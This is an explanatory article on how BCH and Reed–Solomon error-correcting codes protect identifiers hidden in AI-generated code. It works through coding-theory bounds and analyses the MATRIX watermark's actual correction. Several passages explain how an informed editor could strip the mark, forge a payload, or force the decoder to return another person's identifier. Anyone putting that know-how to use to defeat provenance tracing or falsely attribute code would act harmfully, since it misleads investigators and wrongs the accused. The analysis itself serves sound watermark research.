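# How far BCH error-correction guarantees protect a provenance payload in AI-generated code against adversarial edits

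## How is an identifier hidden in generated code, and what is error correction for?

Code watermarking hides an identifier in the text of a program so that someone who finds the program later can read the identifier and learn where the code came from. For AI-generated code, the identifier (the *payload*) might name the provider, the model version or the user account that requested the code. Programmers constantly edit code, and edits damage the payload. Some schemes therefore add extra bits from an error-correcting code, such as a BCH code, which restores the payload exactly if no more than a fixed number of bits are wrong. How well this guarantee protects the payload from someone trying to remove it depends on where the bits are in the program and how each edit affects them.

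### Why trace code at all

Security is the clearest reason to trace generated code to the model that wrote it. When someone finds a vulnerability in the code, the provider needs to know which model release wrote it before it can warn other users and look for the same vulnerability elsewhere. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, add two other reasons: licensing disputes, which arise when a model reproduces copyrighted code from its training data, and university courses that permit some AI tools and prohibit others.

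Investigators now rely on labels outside the program text. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, a university news item from April 2026, describes a project that scanned more than 43,000 security advisories and confirmed 74 vulnerabilities that came from AI coding tools. The project looks for a tool's signature in the change history, such as a co-author line or a bot's e-mail address, so it cannot trace a vulnerability to a tool once someone has removed that signature. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, estimates the true number at 400 to 700. OpenClaw, a project that relies heavily on AI-written code, had over 300 advisories, but Zhao's team could confirm only about 20 cases because OpenClaw's authors had removed most of the traces.

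The labels can also be wrong. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that Git, which records the change history, does not authenticate them, so anyone can add an AI co-author, and that merging several changes into one can lose a genuine label. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, recommends a standard label for AI contributions. This would help when people are willing to be labelled, but not when someone copies a function into another project, because generation logs and platform metadata stay behind. In *SynMark*, Xu, Liu and Yin (2026) give this as the reason for putting the mark in the code itself.

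### Three bits in a short function

A *post-hoc watermark* goes into code after the model has written it, by transforming the finished text. Take this Python function, which counts the exam scores that reach a pass mark:

```python
def count_passes(scores, pass_mark):
    high_scores = []
    for s in scores:
        if s >= pass_mark:
            high_scores.append(s)
    return len(high_scores)
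```

At least three things in it could have been otherwise without changing the result. Each is a *carrier*, a place in the code that can hold one or more hidden bits. Suppose the embedding program and the decoding program share these rules:

- a variable created by an assignment has a name in snake_case for 0 and in camelCase for 1;
- a list built with a loop means 0, and a list built with a comprehension (Python's one-line notation for the same job) means 1;
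- a comparison written with `>` or `>=` means 0, and one written with `<` or `<=` means 1.

The decoder goes through a file function by function, taking the names first and then the other carriers in the order in which they appear. The function above reads 000. To embed the payload 110, the embedder changes the name and the loop and leaves the comparison alone:

```python
def count_passes(scores, pass_mark):
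    highScores = [s for s in scores if s >= pass_mark]
    return len(highScores)
```

The decoder finds camelCase, a comprehension and a `>=`, and returns 110. It needs neither the original function nor the model that wrote it.

Real schemes use more of the same kinds of carrier. Choi and colleagues hide two bits in each variable name by choosing among four naming styles, and one bit in each of eight pairs of equivalent code forms, including the two in this example. Earlier, *Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented CodeMark, which hid bits only in variable names and used a neural network trained to pick names that suit the context. For example, `directory` is a fair substitute for `dir`, but `res` would confuse people. *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented SrcMarker,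 which added choices between equivalent code forms.

This depends on the two forms being equivalent. Yang and colleagues call marked code "useless to anyone" if it fails to compile or behaves differently. The carriers in the example are fairly safe. *List Comprehensions*, a Loyola University Chicago course page, states that every comprehension has an equivalent loop. *Python3 doc, operator reflection*, a post by Angelico (2013) on the Python mailing list, explains that Python treats `<` and `>` as reflections of each other, so `1 < 2` and `2 > 1` are equivalent.

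Other substitutions can change what the code does. Choi and colleagues list `a + b` and `b + a` as a pair, which are equivalent for numbers but not for strings, where order matters. Their worked example also renames a function's parameter from `num_val` to `NumVal`, which would break any call that passes the argument by name. They report that all 1,750 of their marked files still parsed, but this is a weaker test than running them.

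### Marking while the model writes

A *generation-time watermark* is added earlier, while a language model produces the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The watermark scores the possible next tokens and tilts the model towards the high-scoring ones. Marked text therefore contains more high-scoring tokens than would be expected in text written without knowledge of the scores (*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2026). If the scores also depend on the payload, such as a user number or a timestamp, a decoder with the right key can recover it.

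Code gives a model fewer free choices than a story does, so a watermark added during generation is weaker, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) observe in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *RoCoMark* that one altered token can stop a program from compiling. When Xu and colleagues had the model CodeLlama write programs for a standard set of tasks, 21.95% worked at the first attempt without a watermark, but only 2.44% to 8.54% did with four earlier multi-bit watermarks. Their own method kept the figure at 19.72% and read 88.52% of the bits of an 8-bit payload correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Post-hoc marking avoids most of this damage and works on code from any model, even if the person marking the code has no access to the model's internals.

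### What a recovered payload can show

Suppose a decoder returns 110 from a file on the web, and 110 is somebody's account number. A reader might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the file carries a mark, that the mark's payload is 110, or that account 110 produced the code.

Being able to read bits from a function does not show that it carries a mark. The unmarked function above decodes to 000, which is also a possible payload, and any function with three carriers decodes to some payload. Longer payloads make a chance match less likely. An unmarked function matches a given 4-bit identifier by chance one time in 16, and a given 24-bit identifier about one time in 17 million. Xu and colleagues do not address this problem and decode only code that they already expect to carry a mark. The lack of a mark also does not show that a human wrote the code,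 since the code may have come from a model that leaves no mark, or an edit may have destroyed the mark.

Error correction helps with the payload claim by making the decoder more likely to return 110 instead of 111 when a mark is present.

The claim about the source concerns the code's history, and it requires some assurance that nobody else could have put the mark there. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Provenance*, call this authentication and distinguish it from recovering a message. In their example, a trusted service turns code into video and marks the result. The mark is genuine, but a human may have written the code. Deliberate forgery is worse. *Reject and Report* (2026), which concerns images, points out that an adversary who can place a valid watermark on content of their choosing can falsely attribute harmful material to a model. Anyone who knows the three rules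 above can write 110 into their own program.

Error correction gives no protection here and makes the problem slightly worse, because a decoder that corrects more wrong bits accepts more texts as carrying 110. Susser and colleagues explain that a digital signature should break when somebody alters the document, whereas an AI watermark should survive considerable alteration.

### Who edits the code, and what they know

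Most edits are not aimed at the mark. A formatter changes spacing and line breaks, which does not affect any of the three carriers. But a team whose style rules require snake_case will change `highScores` back to `high_scores`, unknowingly undoing part of the mark.

In the scenario of Yang and colleagues, a plagiarist copies someone's open-source code, makes minor changes and republishes it as their own. Another user may want to hide where their code came from, such as a student on a course that forbids the tool. That user received the marked code directly from the provider and never saw an unmarked version. Both may have another language model rewrite the whole program, but they still want a program that works. So the edits that matter most here are *behaviour-preserving*, which means they change the text but not what the program does.

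Researchers disagree about how much to assume such an editor knows. Yang and colleagues consider both an editor who knows only that some transformation carries a mark and one who knows SrcMarker's full implementation. For *MATRIX*, a scheme that uses a BCH code, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume an editor who knows the general framework but not the particular rules, and they accept that someone with the rules could easily strip the mark. Choi and colleagues assume an editor who knows more, including the scheme and its types of carrier, and lacks only a secret key that decides which carrier counts towards which bit. The key does not hide where the carriers are. They also let only the provider use the decoder, because an editor who could query it would learn whether the mark was still there.

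### Four kinds of damage

Turn the comparison in the marked function round, so that `s >= pass_mark` becomes `pass_mark <= s`. The function returns the same counts as before, but the decoder now returns 111 instead of 110. Other small edits to the same function do different kinds of damage:

| Damage | Edit to the marked function | Bits read (should be 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip: a bit read wrongly | Write the comparison as `pass_mark <= s` | 111 |
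| Erasure: a bit known to be unreadable | Rename `highScores` to `passed`, a single word with no visible style | ?10 |
| Insertion: an extra bit | Store the result in a new variable, `pass_count`, and return that | 1010 |
| Deletion: a missing bit | Drop the variable and return `len([...])` directly | 10 |

An erasure does less harm than a flip because the decoder can identify which bit is unreliable. Whether an edit causes an erasure or a flip can depend on the decoder. A decoder that skipped single-word names would treat the change to `passed` as a deletion.

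Insertions and deletions do more damage than they appear to, because they shift every bit after them. A decoder that reads three bits takes 101 from the third row, so one new variable makes two bits wrong. The fourth row has only two bits, so the decoder takes the first bit of the next function as the third.

### Three copies and a vote

The simplest protection is to embed the payload several times. Embedding 110 in three functions like this one gives the file the string 110 110 110, called the payload's *codeword*. The decoder collects the three copies of each bit and takes a majority vote. If someone reverses one comparison, the string might become 111 110 110. The vote on the last bit is then two to one for 0, so the decoder still recovers the payload. This three-fold repetition code always corrects a single flip, and it corrects several flips if no two hit copies of the same bit.

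If two of the three copies of a bit are flipped, the decoder returns the wrong identifier. For example, reversing the comparison in two of the functions changes the string to 111 111 110, and the decoder returns 111 instead of 110 with no sign of an error. This is called a *miscorrection*. It can easily happen, because all three copies of the last bit are stored in comparisons, and a programmer who prefers `<=` will rewrite all three.

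Voting tolerates erasures better than flips. The decoder can lose two copies of a bit and still use the third, although one flip and one erasure on the same bit leave a tie. Choi and colleagues' decoder treats a tie as an erasure and passes it to a second error-correcting code. In their typical mid-sized file, each bit has about two votes, so a single flipped carrier usually produces a tie. The second code fills in three such erasures in more than 99% of cases.

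Voting gives little protection against insertions. If an edit adds the variable `pass_count` to the first of the three functions, the first nine bits become 101 011 011. The vote gives 011, and the last bit is wrong even though all three copies agree on it. Some decoders allow for shifts by comparing the bits they read with every possible codeword. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026), a generation-time scheme for text, picks the nearest codeword by either Hamming distance, which counts flips, or Levenshtein distance, which also counts insertions and deletions.

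Repetition also uses a lot of a program's limited room. Three copies of a 24-bit payload take 72 bits. In the collection that Choi and colleagues used, a group of human-written Python files averaging 94 lines had room for 66 bits each, and programs written by the model Llama 4 had room for 52 bits in 59 lines. Three copies would not fit in the average file in either group, and they would guarantee the correction of only one flip. BCH codes can guarantee the correction of more flips with fewer spare bits.

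## What exactly does a BCH code guarantee?

A BCH code turns a payload of k bits into a codeword of n bits, and the decoder recovers the exact payload whenever at most t of those n bits have flipped. The (63,24) code, for example, turns 24 bits into 63 and corrects up to t = 7 flips. Three plain copies of the same payload would take 72 bits and guarantee correction of only one flip. The BCH guarantee is a mathematical theorem, so it holds no matter which seven bits are flipped, but it doesn't cover eight or more flips.

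### How to build one

BCH codes are named after Alexis Hocquenghem, who discovered them in 1959, and Raj Chandra Bose and D. K. Ray-Chaudhuri, who discovered them independently in 1960. *Introduction to Bose-Chaudhuri-Hocquenghem Codes*, a NASA tutorial (Tretter, 1967), describes their result as a constructive proof that, for codewords of length 2ᵐ − 1, there is a code that corrects t errors and needs at most m × t check bits (the bits added to the payload). With m = 4, the codeword has 15 bits. Correcting two errors takes 4 × 2 = 8 check bits and leaves seven for the payload, which is why this is called the (15,7) code.

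The construction uses a finite field, which is a finite set of elements that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided without leaving the set. For codewords of 15 bits the field has 16 elements, each written as four bits. To add two elements, write 1 wherever their bits differ and 0 wherever they agree. Any element added to itself therefore gives zero, and subtraction is the same as addition. For multiplication, every element except zero is a power of one element, α:

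| Power | Bits | Power | Bits | Power | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α⁰ | 0001 | α⁵ | 0110 | α¹⁰ | 0111 |
| α¹ | 0010 | α⁶ | 1100 | α¹¹ | 1110 |
| α² | 0100 | α⁷ | 1011 | α¹² | 1111 |
| α³ | 1000 | α⁸ | 0101 | α¹³ | 1101 |
| α⁴ | 0011 | α⁹ | 1010 | α¹⁴ | 1001 |

To multiply two elements, add their exponents, and subtract 15 if the total is 15 or more.

The codeword's positions run from 14 on the left to 0 on the right, and position i has the label αⁱ. A 15-bit word belongs to the (15,7) code exactly when the labels of all the positions that hold a 1 add up to zero and the cubes of those labels also add up to zero. Each sum is four bits long, so each condition uses four check bits.

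Textbooks usually put this in terms of polynomials. The bits of a word are the coefficients of a polynomial, and the codewords are the multiples of a *generator polynomial*, g(x). This is the polynomial of lowest degree, with coefficients 0 and 1, that has α, α², α³ and so on up to α²ᵗ among its roots. Han, in *BCH Codes*, a set of lecture notes, works it out for the (15,7) code:

g(x) = x⁸ + x⁷ + x⁶ + x⁴ + 1

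Checking the 2t roots takes only t separate tests, because a polynomial with coefficients 0 and 1 that has α as a root also has α², α⁴ and α⁸ as roots. The code therefore needs m × t check bits rather than twice that.

The consecutive powers ensure that any two codewords differ in at least 2t + 1 positions. Suppose two codewords differed in w positions, where w is at most 2t. Adding them would give a third codeword with 1s in exactly those w positions. The labels of those positions would add up to zero, and so would their squares, their cubes and every power up to the 2t-th. The first w of these equations form a square system, and its matrix of powers (a Vandermonde matrix) has a non-zero determinant because the labels are all different. The only solution sets every unknown to 0, but the third codeword would require every unknown to be 1, so the two codewords cannot exist.

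Any two codewords therefore differ in at least 2t + 1 positions. If t bits of a codeword flip, the result is still at least t + 1 flips away from every other codeword, so the original is the only codeword within t flips and the decoder can recover it. In the (15,7) code the minimum distance is exactly 5, since g(x) is a codeword with five 1s.

### Encoding seven bits

Take the payload 0000110. The encoder puts it in positions 14 to 8 and fills positions 7 to 0 with check bits, which are the remainder when the payload's polynomial is divided by g(x). This payload has 1s in positions 10 and 9, so its polynomial is x¹⁰ + x⁹. The division takes two steps:

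x¹⁰ + x⁹ + x²·g(x) = x⁸ + x⁶ + x²

x⁸ + x⁶ + x² + g(x) = x⁷ + x⁴ + x² + 1

The remainder has 1s in positions 7, 4, 2 and 0, so the check bits are 10010101 and the codeword is 0000110 10010101. The codeword would fit in five functions like `count_passes`, which has three carriers.

### Finding two flips

Suppose someone's edits flip the bits in positions 10 and 3. The decoder, which has no record of the original, repeats the two tests on the altered word, 0000010 10011101. The labels of the positions that hold a 1 add up to 1111, which is α¹², and their cubes add up to 1011, which is α⁷. Coding theorists call these sums *syndromes*. Both would be zero for an undamaged codeword, so their values here depend only on the flips.

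Let X and Y be the labels of the two flipped positions. Then:

- X + Y = α¹²
- X³ + Y³ = α⁷

In this field X³ + Y³ equals (X + Y)³ + XY(X + Y), so the decoder can work out the product of the two labels:

XY = α⁷/α¹² + (α¹²)² = α¹⁰ + α⁹ = α¹³

The decoder then looks for two labels whose sum is α¹² and whose product is α¹³. Their exponents must add up to 13 or 28, because α¹⁵ = 1. Of the pairs that meet this condition, only α¹⁰ and α³ have the right sum, since 0111 + 1000 = 1111. The decoder flips positions 10 and 3 back and returns 0000110.

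W. W. Peterson published the first decoding method of this kind in 1960. Larger values of t add more unknowns and more syndromes, but the decoder still computes the syndromes, solves for a polynomial whose roots give the damaged positions, and flips those positions back. According to Error Correction Zoo's *Binary BCH code*, the amount of computation grows with the cube of the codeword's length in Peterson's method and with its square in the later Berlekamp–Massey method. Both are practical for the short codewords that fit in a source file.

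### What three flips can do

Flipping positions 7, 6 and 4 of the same codeword, 0000110 10010101, changes only check bits, so the seven payload bits are still correct. The decoder receives 0000110 01000101.

Another codeword, 0000111 01000100, is two flips away from this word, while the true one is three flips away. The decoder therefore flips positions 8 and 0 and returns the payload 0000111, with no warning that this is a miscorrection. Reading the first seven carriers and ignoring the check bits would have given the right payload.

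Flipping positions 3, 1 and 0 instead leaves no pair of labels that fits both syndromes, so the decoder reports that it cannot decode the word.

Three flips can fall on 15 positions in 455 patterns. The decoder miscorrects when all three fall among the five positions where the true codeword differs from one of its nearest neighbours. Every codeword in this code has 18 neighbours at distance five. Each neighbour accounts for ten patterns, and no pattern belongs to two neighbours. So 180 patterns, about 40%, produce a wrong payload, and the other 275 produce a reported failure. Some decoders try to correct more than t flips, but they have to guess or return a list of candidates.

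### The flips do not have to be random

The guarantee holds even when someone chooses which bits to flip, because the proof above does not use probability. Tretter describes BCH codes as the most efficient algebraic codes known for "correcting random errors", and Han also calls them "random error-correcting" codes. Both are using "random" in the engineering sense, for errors scattered through a codeword rather than close together in a burst.

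Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2026), in *Essential Coding Theory*, call a code t-error-correcting if one decoder recovers every message after any channel that changes at most t symbols. The channel can be any function of the codeword, so the errors can depend on the whole codeword and fall in the worst possible positions. Even an editor who knows the payload, the secret key and the decoder's source code cannot prevent the decoder from recovering the payload with t or fewer flips.

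Randomness does matter for how often the damage exceeds t. Suppose ordinary editing flips each bit of a (63,24) codeword independently with 5% probability. The average file then has about three flips, and 1.3% of files have eight or more, which puts them beyond the guarantee. If the flip rate doubles to 10%, that share rises to 29%.

An editor who wants to remove the payload can flip eight bits, 12.7% of the codeword, and a decoder that corrects up to seven errors will fail every time. If the editor picks the eight positions blindly, the decoder will almost always report a failure. But every codeword in this code has a neighbour that differs from it in exactly 15 positions. An editor who knows which carrier holds which bit can flip eight of those positions, and the decoder will then flip the other seven and return someone else's identifier.

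The 1.3% figure also depends on the flips being independent. If one file in ten goes through a restyling that flips half its bits, and nobody touches the others, the average flip rate is still 5%, but 10% of files lose their payload.

A very small failure estimate may not account for deliberate edits. Che, Du and Gao (2026) use the (63,10) code, which corrects up to 13 flips, in *TimeMark*, a generation-time watermark for text. They estimate the chance of failing to recover the embedded bits at 6.4 × 10⁻³⁴, and they identified the generation time correctly in all 800 of their trials. The estimate covers noise from the model's own word choices, which they treat as independent while noting that they are not. It also assumes that nobody edits the text, so it doesn't apply to an editor who makes 14 chosen flips.

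### How much each code corrects

The lengths and correction radii below come from the table in Han. The last column gives the share of random n-bit strings that the decoder would accept as damaged codewords, which affects the rate of false matches.

| Code (n,k) | Possible payloads | t | t/n | Random words that decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7,4) | 16 | 1 | 14.3% | 100% |
| (15,7) | 128 | 2 | 13.3% | 47% |
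| (31,11) | 2,048 | 5 | 16.1% | 20% |
| (63,24) | 16.8 million | 7 | 11.1% | 0.11% |
| (63,10) | 1,024 | 13 | 20.6% | 0.15% |
| (127,29) | 537 million | 21 | 16.5% | 0.0002% |
| (127,8) | 256 | 31 | 24.4% | 0.00008% |

For a fixed number of carriers, a BCH code can correct more errors when the payload is smaller. A provider that cuts its identifier from 24 bits to 10 can correct 13 flipped bits out of 63 instead of 7, but can then distinguish only 1,024 accounts or model versions.

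BCH codes can be shortened to lengths other than 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127. Tretter explains how to do this by fixing some of the payload bits at 0 and leaving them out of the codeword. Shortening does not reduce the minimum distance. For example, the (63,36) code corrects five flips. Fixing 12 of its payload bits gives a code that holds 24 payload bits in a 51-bit codeword and still corrects five flips. This code would just fit the average Llama 4 program that Choi and colleagues measured. The full (63,24) code would fit the average human-written file they measured, though many files have less room than the average.

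### Could a better code correct more?

Two classical results limit what any binary code can guarantee, whether it is a BCH code or not. The first is the Hamming bound, which comes from counting. Let V be the number of words within t flips of a given codeword, including the codeword itself:

V = 1 + n + C(n,2) + … + C(n,t)

Here C(n,t) is the number of ways to choose t positions out of n. If the code corrects every pattern of t flips, the groups of words around two codewords cannot overlap, because the decoder would not know which codeword to return for a word in both. All the groups have to fit among the 2ⁿ possible words:

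2ᵏ × V ≤ 2ⁿ

For the (15,7) code, the number of words within two flips of a codeword is V = 1 + 15 + 105 = 121, so the 128 codewords and their neighbors take up 128 × 121 = 15,488 of the 32,768 possible words. Correcting three flips would require 576 words per codeword, or 73,728 in total, which is more than exist. So no 15-bit code with 128 payloads can correct every pattern of three flips. The (63,24) BCH code is further from its limit, since it corrects seven flips and the Hamming bound would allow up to ten.

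The Plotkin bound is more important for an editor who can make many changes. Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2017), in *What Can and Cannot Be Done-I*, prove it by turning codewords into vectors, but for binary codes a count of pairs is enough. Suppose there are M codewords, and look at one position. If a of the codewords have a 1 there, then a × (M − a) pairs of codewords differ in that position. This number is never more than M²/4, so over all n positions the differences add up to at most nM²/4. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair must differ in at least d positions. Putting these together gives:

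d ≤ (n/2) × M/(M − 1)

With two possible payloads, d can be as large as n, and the code can correct errors in almost half its bits. With four, d is at most two-thirds of n. As the number of possible payloads grows, the limit on d falls towards half of n. The correction radius is about half of d, so its limit falls towards a quarter of n.

The (127,8) BCH code has the largest correction radius possible for its size. With 256 payloads and 127 bits, the bound limits the minimum distance to 63 and therefore the correction radius to 31, which the BCH code achieves.

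Larger payloads lower the limit further. *The Elias-Bassalygo Bound* (Guruswami and Cary, 2006) gives the Plotkin bound for long binary codes as R ≤ 1 − 2δ, where R is the payload's share of the codeword (k/n) and δ is d/n. The correctable share of bits is therefore at most about (1 − R)/4, or roughly 15% for the (63,24) code, whose payload takes up 38% of the codeword.

No binary code with a useful number of payloads can guarantee recovery against an editor who can flip any quarter of the carriers. A longer program has more carriers, so the editor has to make more changes, but the fraction stays the same. Error Correction Zoo lists BCH codes as "asymptotically bad", which means that as codewords grow, if the payload keeps a fixed share of the codeword, the share of bits the codes can correct shrinks towards zero.

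### Unreadable bits cost half as much

If a codeword has e erasures and s flips, the decoder is certain to recover the payload as long as:

e + 2s ≤ d − 1

This is because any two codewords that differ in at least d positions still differ in at least d − e after the e unreadable positions are removed from every codeword. The usual rule for flips then applies to the remaining positions. The (15,7) code, with d = 5, can therefore correct four erasures, two erasures and one flip, or two flips. The (63,24) code, with d = 15, can correct 14 erasures, or six erasures and four flips.

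A decoder that corrects only flips can still use this rule. It decodes once with all the erased positions set to 0 and once with them all set to 1. At least one of these fillings is wrong in at most half of the erased positions, so that attempt stays within t flips. If the two attempts give different payloads, the decoder keeps the one whose codeword matches more of the bits it could read.

A watermark decoder should therefore mark unreadable carriers as erasures instead of guessing their bits. If 14 of the 63 carriers are unreadable and the rest are intact, a decoder that marks the 14 as erasures always recovers the payload. If it guesses each bit at random instead, it fails about 40% of the time because eight or more guesses are wrong.

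An editor trying to destroy the payload does more damage by flipping a bit than by erasing it. Renaming `highScores` to `high_scores` flips a bit, which counts as two towards the limit of d − 1. Renaming it to `passed` erases the bit, which counts as one if the decoder recognises the erasure. The rule also requires every surviving bit to be in its proper position, so it does not cover insertions and deletions.

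### Decoding a word that was never marked

A BCH decoder returns a payload whenever the bits it reads are within t flips of some codeword. For random bits, the chance of this is 2ᵏ × V/2ⁿ, where 2ᵏ is the number of codewords, 2ⁿ is the number of possible words, and V, as in the Hamming bound, is the number of words within t flips of a given codeword.

For the (7,4) code the share is 100%. Each of the 16 codewords has a group of eight words, and 16 × 8 = 128, the number of possible 7-bit strings. The decoder therefore never reports a failure. It finds a payload in any seven carriers, and if someone flips two bits of a marked program, it always returns the wrong payload. Han notes that the BCH codes that correct one flip are the same as the older Hamming codes, all of which have this property.

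The (15,7) decoder accepts 15,488 of 32,768 words, or 47%. For the (63,24) code, V is about 629 million, and the share falls to 0.11%. A scan of a million unmarked files with random-looking carriers would still return about 1,100 payloads. The chance that a random file decodes to one particular account is about one in 15 billion, far lower than the chance of matching 24 bare bits. The check bits therefore help filter out coincidences here, even though the decoder tolerates seven errors.

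The same percentages apply roughly to a marked program that has been edited so heavily that its bits bear little relation to the original codeword. The (63,24) decoder will nearly always report a failure, so the provider loses its evidence. The (15,7) decoder will identify the wrong account almost half the time.

A provider that worries more about false accusations can have the decoder correct fewer flips than the code allows. If the (63,24) decoder accepts only words within three flips of a codeword, it will accept a random word as marked about once in 13 million attempts. An editor would then need at least 12 flips to produce a wrong payload, up from eight, but four flips would be enough to make decoding fail.

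But unmarked code is not random, and the calculation misses one common case. The all-zero word is a codeword in every BCH code, since it passes both tests trivially. Under the example rules, a programmer who uses snake_case, writes loops and prefers `>` produces only 0s. With the (63,24) code, the decoder would correct up to seven exceptions and return the payload 000…0, so a provider should never assign that payload to anyone. Nie and colleagues take a similar precaution in MATRIX, where they treat an all-zero reading as unmarked and avoid embedding one. With a code that corrects several flips, the provider also has to discard any reading that decodes to the all-zero payload.

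### Reed–Solomon codes

Some code watermarks use a Reed–Solomon code, which is a BCH code over larger symbols. Each position in the codeword holds a field element, such as a block of four bits. The decoder corrects up to t wrong blocks, no matter how many bits in each block are wrong.

The generator polynomial still has 2t consecutive powers of α as roots, but its coefficients can now be any elements of the field. Including one root therefore doesn't require including others, so each root adds only one check symbol. The code needs exactly 2t check symbols and has a minimum distance of 2t + 1, which is the largest the Singleton bound allows for its length and payload size.

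Choi and colleagues test a Reed–Solomon code for comparison with their own scheme. They divide a 24-bit payload into six symbols of four bits and add four check symbols, making ten symbols, or 40 bits. The code corrects any two wrong symbols or any four erased ones. The rule above covers mixtures of errors and erasures, with symbols in place of bits.

A shortened binary BCH code can hold the same 24-bit payload in 42 bits and correct any three flips. The Reed–Solomon decoder corrects eight flips that all fall inside two symbols, where the BCH decoder fails, but it fails on three flips in three different symbols, which the BCH decoder corrects. The Reed–Solomon code is the better choice when one edit tends to damage several neighbouring bits, and the BCH code is better when an editor can spread the damage out.

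## How much correction do code watermarks that use BCH codes actually get?

In its main tests, MATRIX uses a BCH-style code that is not guaranteed to correct even one flipped bit. The watermark still survives most renaming and refactoring because MATRIX writes the payload into each program twice, once in the variable names and once in the choice of code forms. A longer code could correct a flipped bit, but in the only test of one, fewer than half of the programs had room for it. MATRIX also gives up much of that correction to make the watermark harder to recognise.

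### How MATRIX marks a program

Nie and colleagues designed MATRIX as a post-hoc watermark for Python. It has a name channel in the variable names and a separate form channel in the choices between equivalent code forms. A carrier in either channel holds 1 if a particular transformation is present and 0 if not. Each variable provides three carriers in the name channel, because MATRIX can add a trailing underscore, capitalise the first letter or attach a suffix that suits the context. In one of their examples, `factorial` becomes `Factorial_val`.

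To embed the payload 01, MATRIX takes the same steps in each channel:

1. It encodes the payload as a codeword, here 0101.
2. It puts the carriers in a fixed, secret order and divides them into four groups, one for each bit of the codeword. In the name channel, the three carriers of one variable make up a group.
3. It requires each group to show the right bit. A group shows 1 if the number of its carriers that hold 1 reaches a set threshold, and 0 otherwise.
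4. It also requires four parity equations to hold, one for each bit of the codeword. Each equation adds up a selection of carriers, which may come from any group. The total must be odd if the codeword bit is 1 and even if it is 0.
5. It picks at random one setting of the carriers that meets all these conditions, and rewrites the program to match.

Each organisation has its own *parity-check matrix*, which lists the carriers that go into each equation. The matrix therefore identifies the organisation, and the payload identifies a person or model version within it.

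The decoder reads the carriers, works out each group's bit, and checks whether the equations give the same bits. If all the bits match in at least one channel, the decoder classifies the program as marked and decodes that channel's bits into a payload.

### One changed carrier can silence a channel

Grouping the carriers would by itself correct errors much as the majority vote among three copies does, but the parity equations prevent this. Suppose a group has three carriers and a threshold of two, and its equation adds up all three. All three carriers must hold 1 to encode a 1, because at least two must hold 1 and the total must be odd. If an edit changes the last carrier to 0, the decoder reads 110. The count still correctly gives 1, but the total is now even, so the equation gives 0. The decoder rejects the whole channel because the two results disagree.

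Something similar happens with any matrix that includes every carrier in at least one equation. Changing one carrier reverses the result of every equation that contains it, but it can affect the count in only one group. The check still passes only if the carrier appears in a single equation, the one for its own group, and the change moves that group across the threshold, which flips the codeword bit. So after one carrier changes, either the check fails or the BCH decoder receives a wrong bit, and the BCH code can help only in the second case.

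Several changes can cancel out in the equations and leave the codeword intact. Nie and colleagues attribute some of MATRIX's robustness to this, because many different settings of the carriers satisfy the same equations. But nothing guarantees that an editor's changes will cancel. If editing leaves the carriers in a channel effectively random, four equations all hold about one time in 16, and after that much editing the groups may show a different payload.

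### What the tests measured

Nie and colleagues watermarked code that GPT-4 and StarCoder wrote for three standard programming benchmarks, APPS, HumanEval and MBPP. In this table, "detection" means that at least one channel passed the parity check.

| Code tested | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, unedited | Detection | 96.95–100%, average 99.20% |
| Unmarked | False detection | 0–3.05% |
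| Marked, unedited | Exact recovery of the payload | 100% |
| Marked by another organisation | Share not wrongly claimed | 91.8–100% |
| Marked, variables renamed at random | Detection | 96–98.67% |
| Marked, refactored by a rule-based tool | Detection | 92–98% |
| Marked, reformatted | Detection | 97–100% |

Only one row is about the payload, and it covers unedited code. The figures for edited code show how often MATRIX still detected a watermark, not how often it recovered the right identity. They also come from programs marked in both channels, which gave MATRIX two chances to detect a mark.

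The 100% recovery rate is also little evidence of how well the BCH code corrects errors. MATRIX sets every carrier it uses, applying the transformation for a 1 and reversing it for a 0, so an unedited program should contain no errors except those MATRIX introduces. The test on 2,614 programs shows that MATRIX can reliably write and read its marks.

Accepting a program when either channel passes makes false detections more common. The highest rate, 3.05%, is for GPT-4's unmarked answers to HumanEval, and it falls to zero if both channels must pass. MATRIX also rejects all-zero readings, because a program with none of its transformations satisfies every equation and would otherwise pass.

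In the organisation test, each of three simulated organisations had its own matrix, and the test measured whether one organisation's check would accept code that another had marked. In the worst case, about one in 12 marked programs also passed another organisation's check. Nie and colleagues attribute this to small overlaps between the matrices. The decoder identifies the organisation before it decodes the payload, so a stronger BCH code would not prevent these false matches.

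### Two bits written twice

The main tests use a code with four codewords: 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. Nie and colleagues call it a simplified (4,2,1) BCH code, where the 1 means it corrects one error. But each codeword is the two-bit payload written twice, so if the copies disagree, the decoder cannot tell which one is right.

The codewords 0000 and 0101 differ in only two positions, so the minimum distance is 2 and the correction radius is 0. No four-bit code with four codewords can correct one flip, because by the Hamming bound it would need 4 × 5 = 20 different words, and only 16 exist.

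One more bit would have been enough to correct any single flip, because the five-bit codewords 00000, 01101, 10110 and 11011 all differ from each other in at least three positions. In MATRIX, the extra bit would take one more group of three carriers in each channel.

To make the mark less recognisable, MATRIX picks a word at random from a list for each payload, so it does not always embed the codeword itself. The list below comes from Nie and colleagues. The last three columns count the outcomes when one bit of an embedded word flips and the decoder looks up the result in the same list, treating 0000 as payload 00.

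| Payload | Codeword | Words MATRIX may embed | Right payload | Wrong payload | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0000 | 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 01 | 0101 | 0101, 0111, 1101 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1010 | 1010, 1011, 1110 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 11 | 1111 | 1111 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

For example, MATRIX may embed the payload 00 as 0001. If the second bit flips, the decoder receives 0101 and returns 01, which identifies someone else. The same flip can also turn 0101 into 0001, which decodes to 00.

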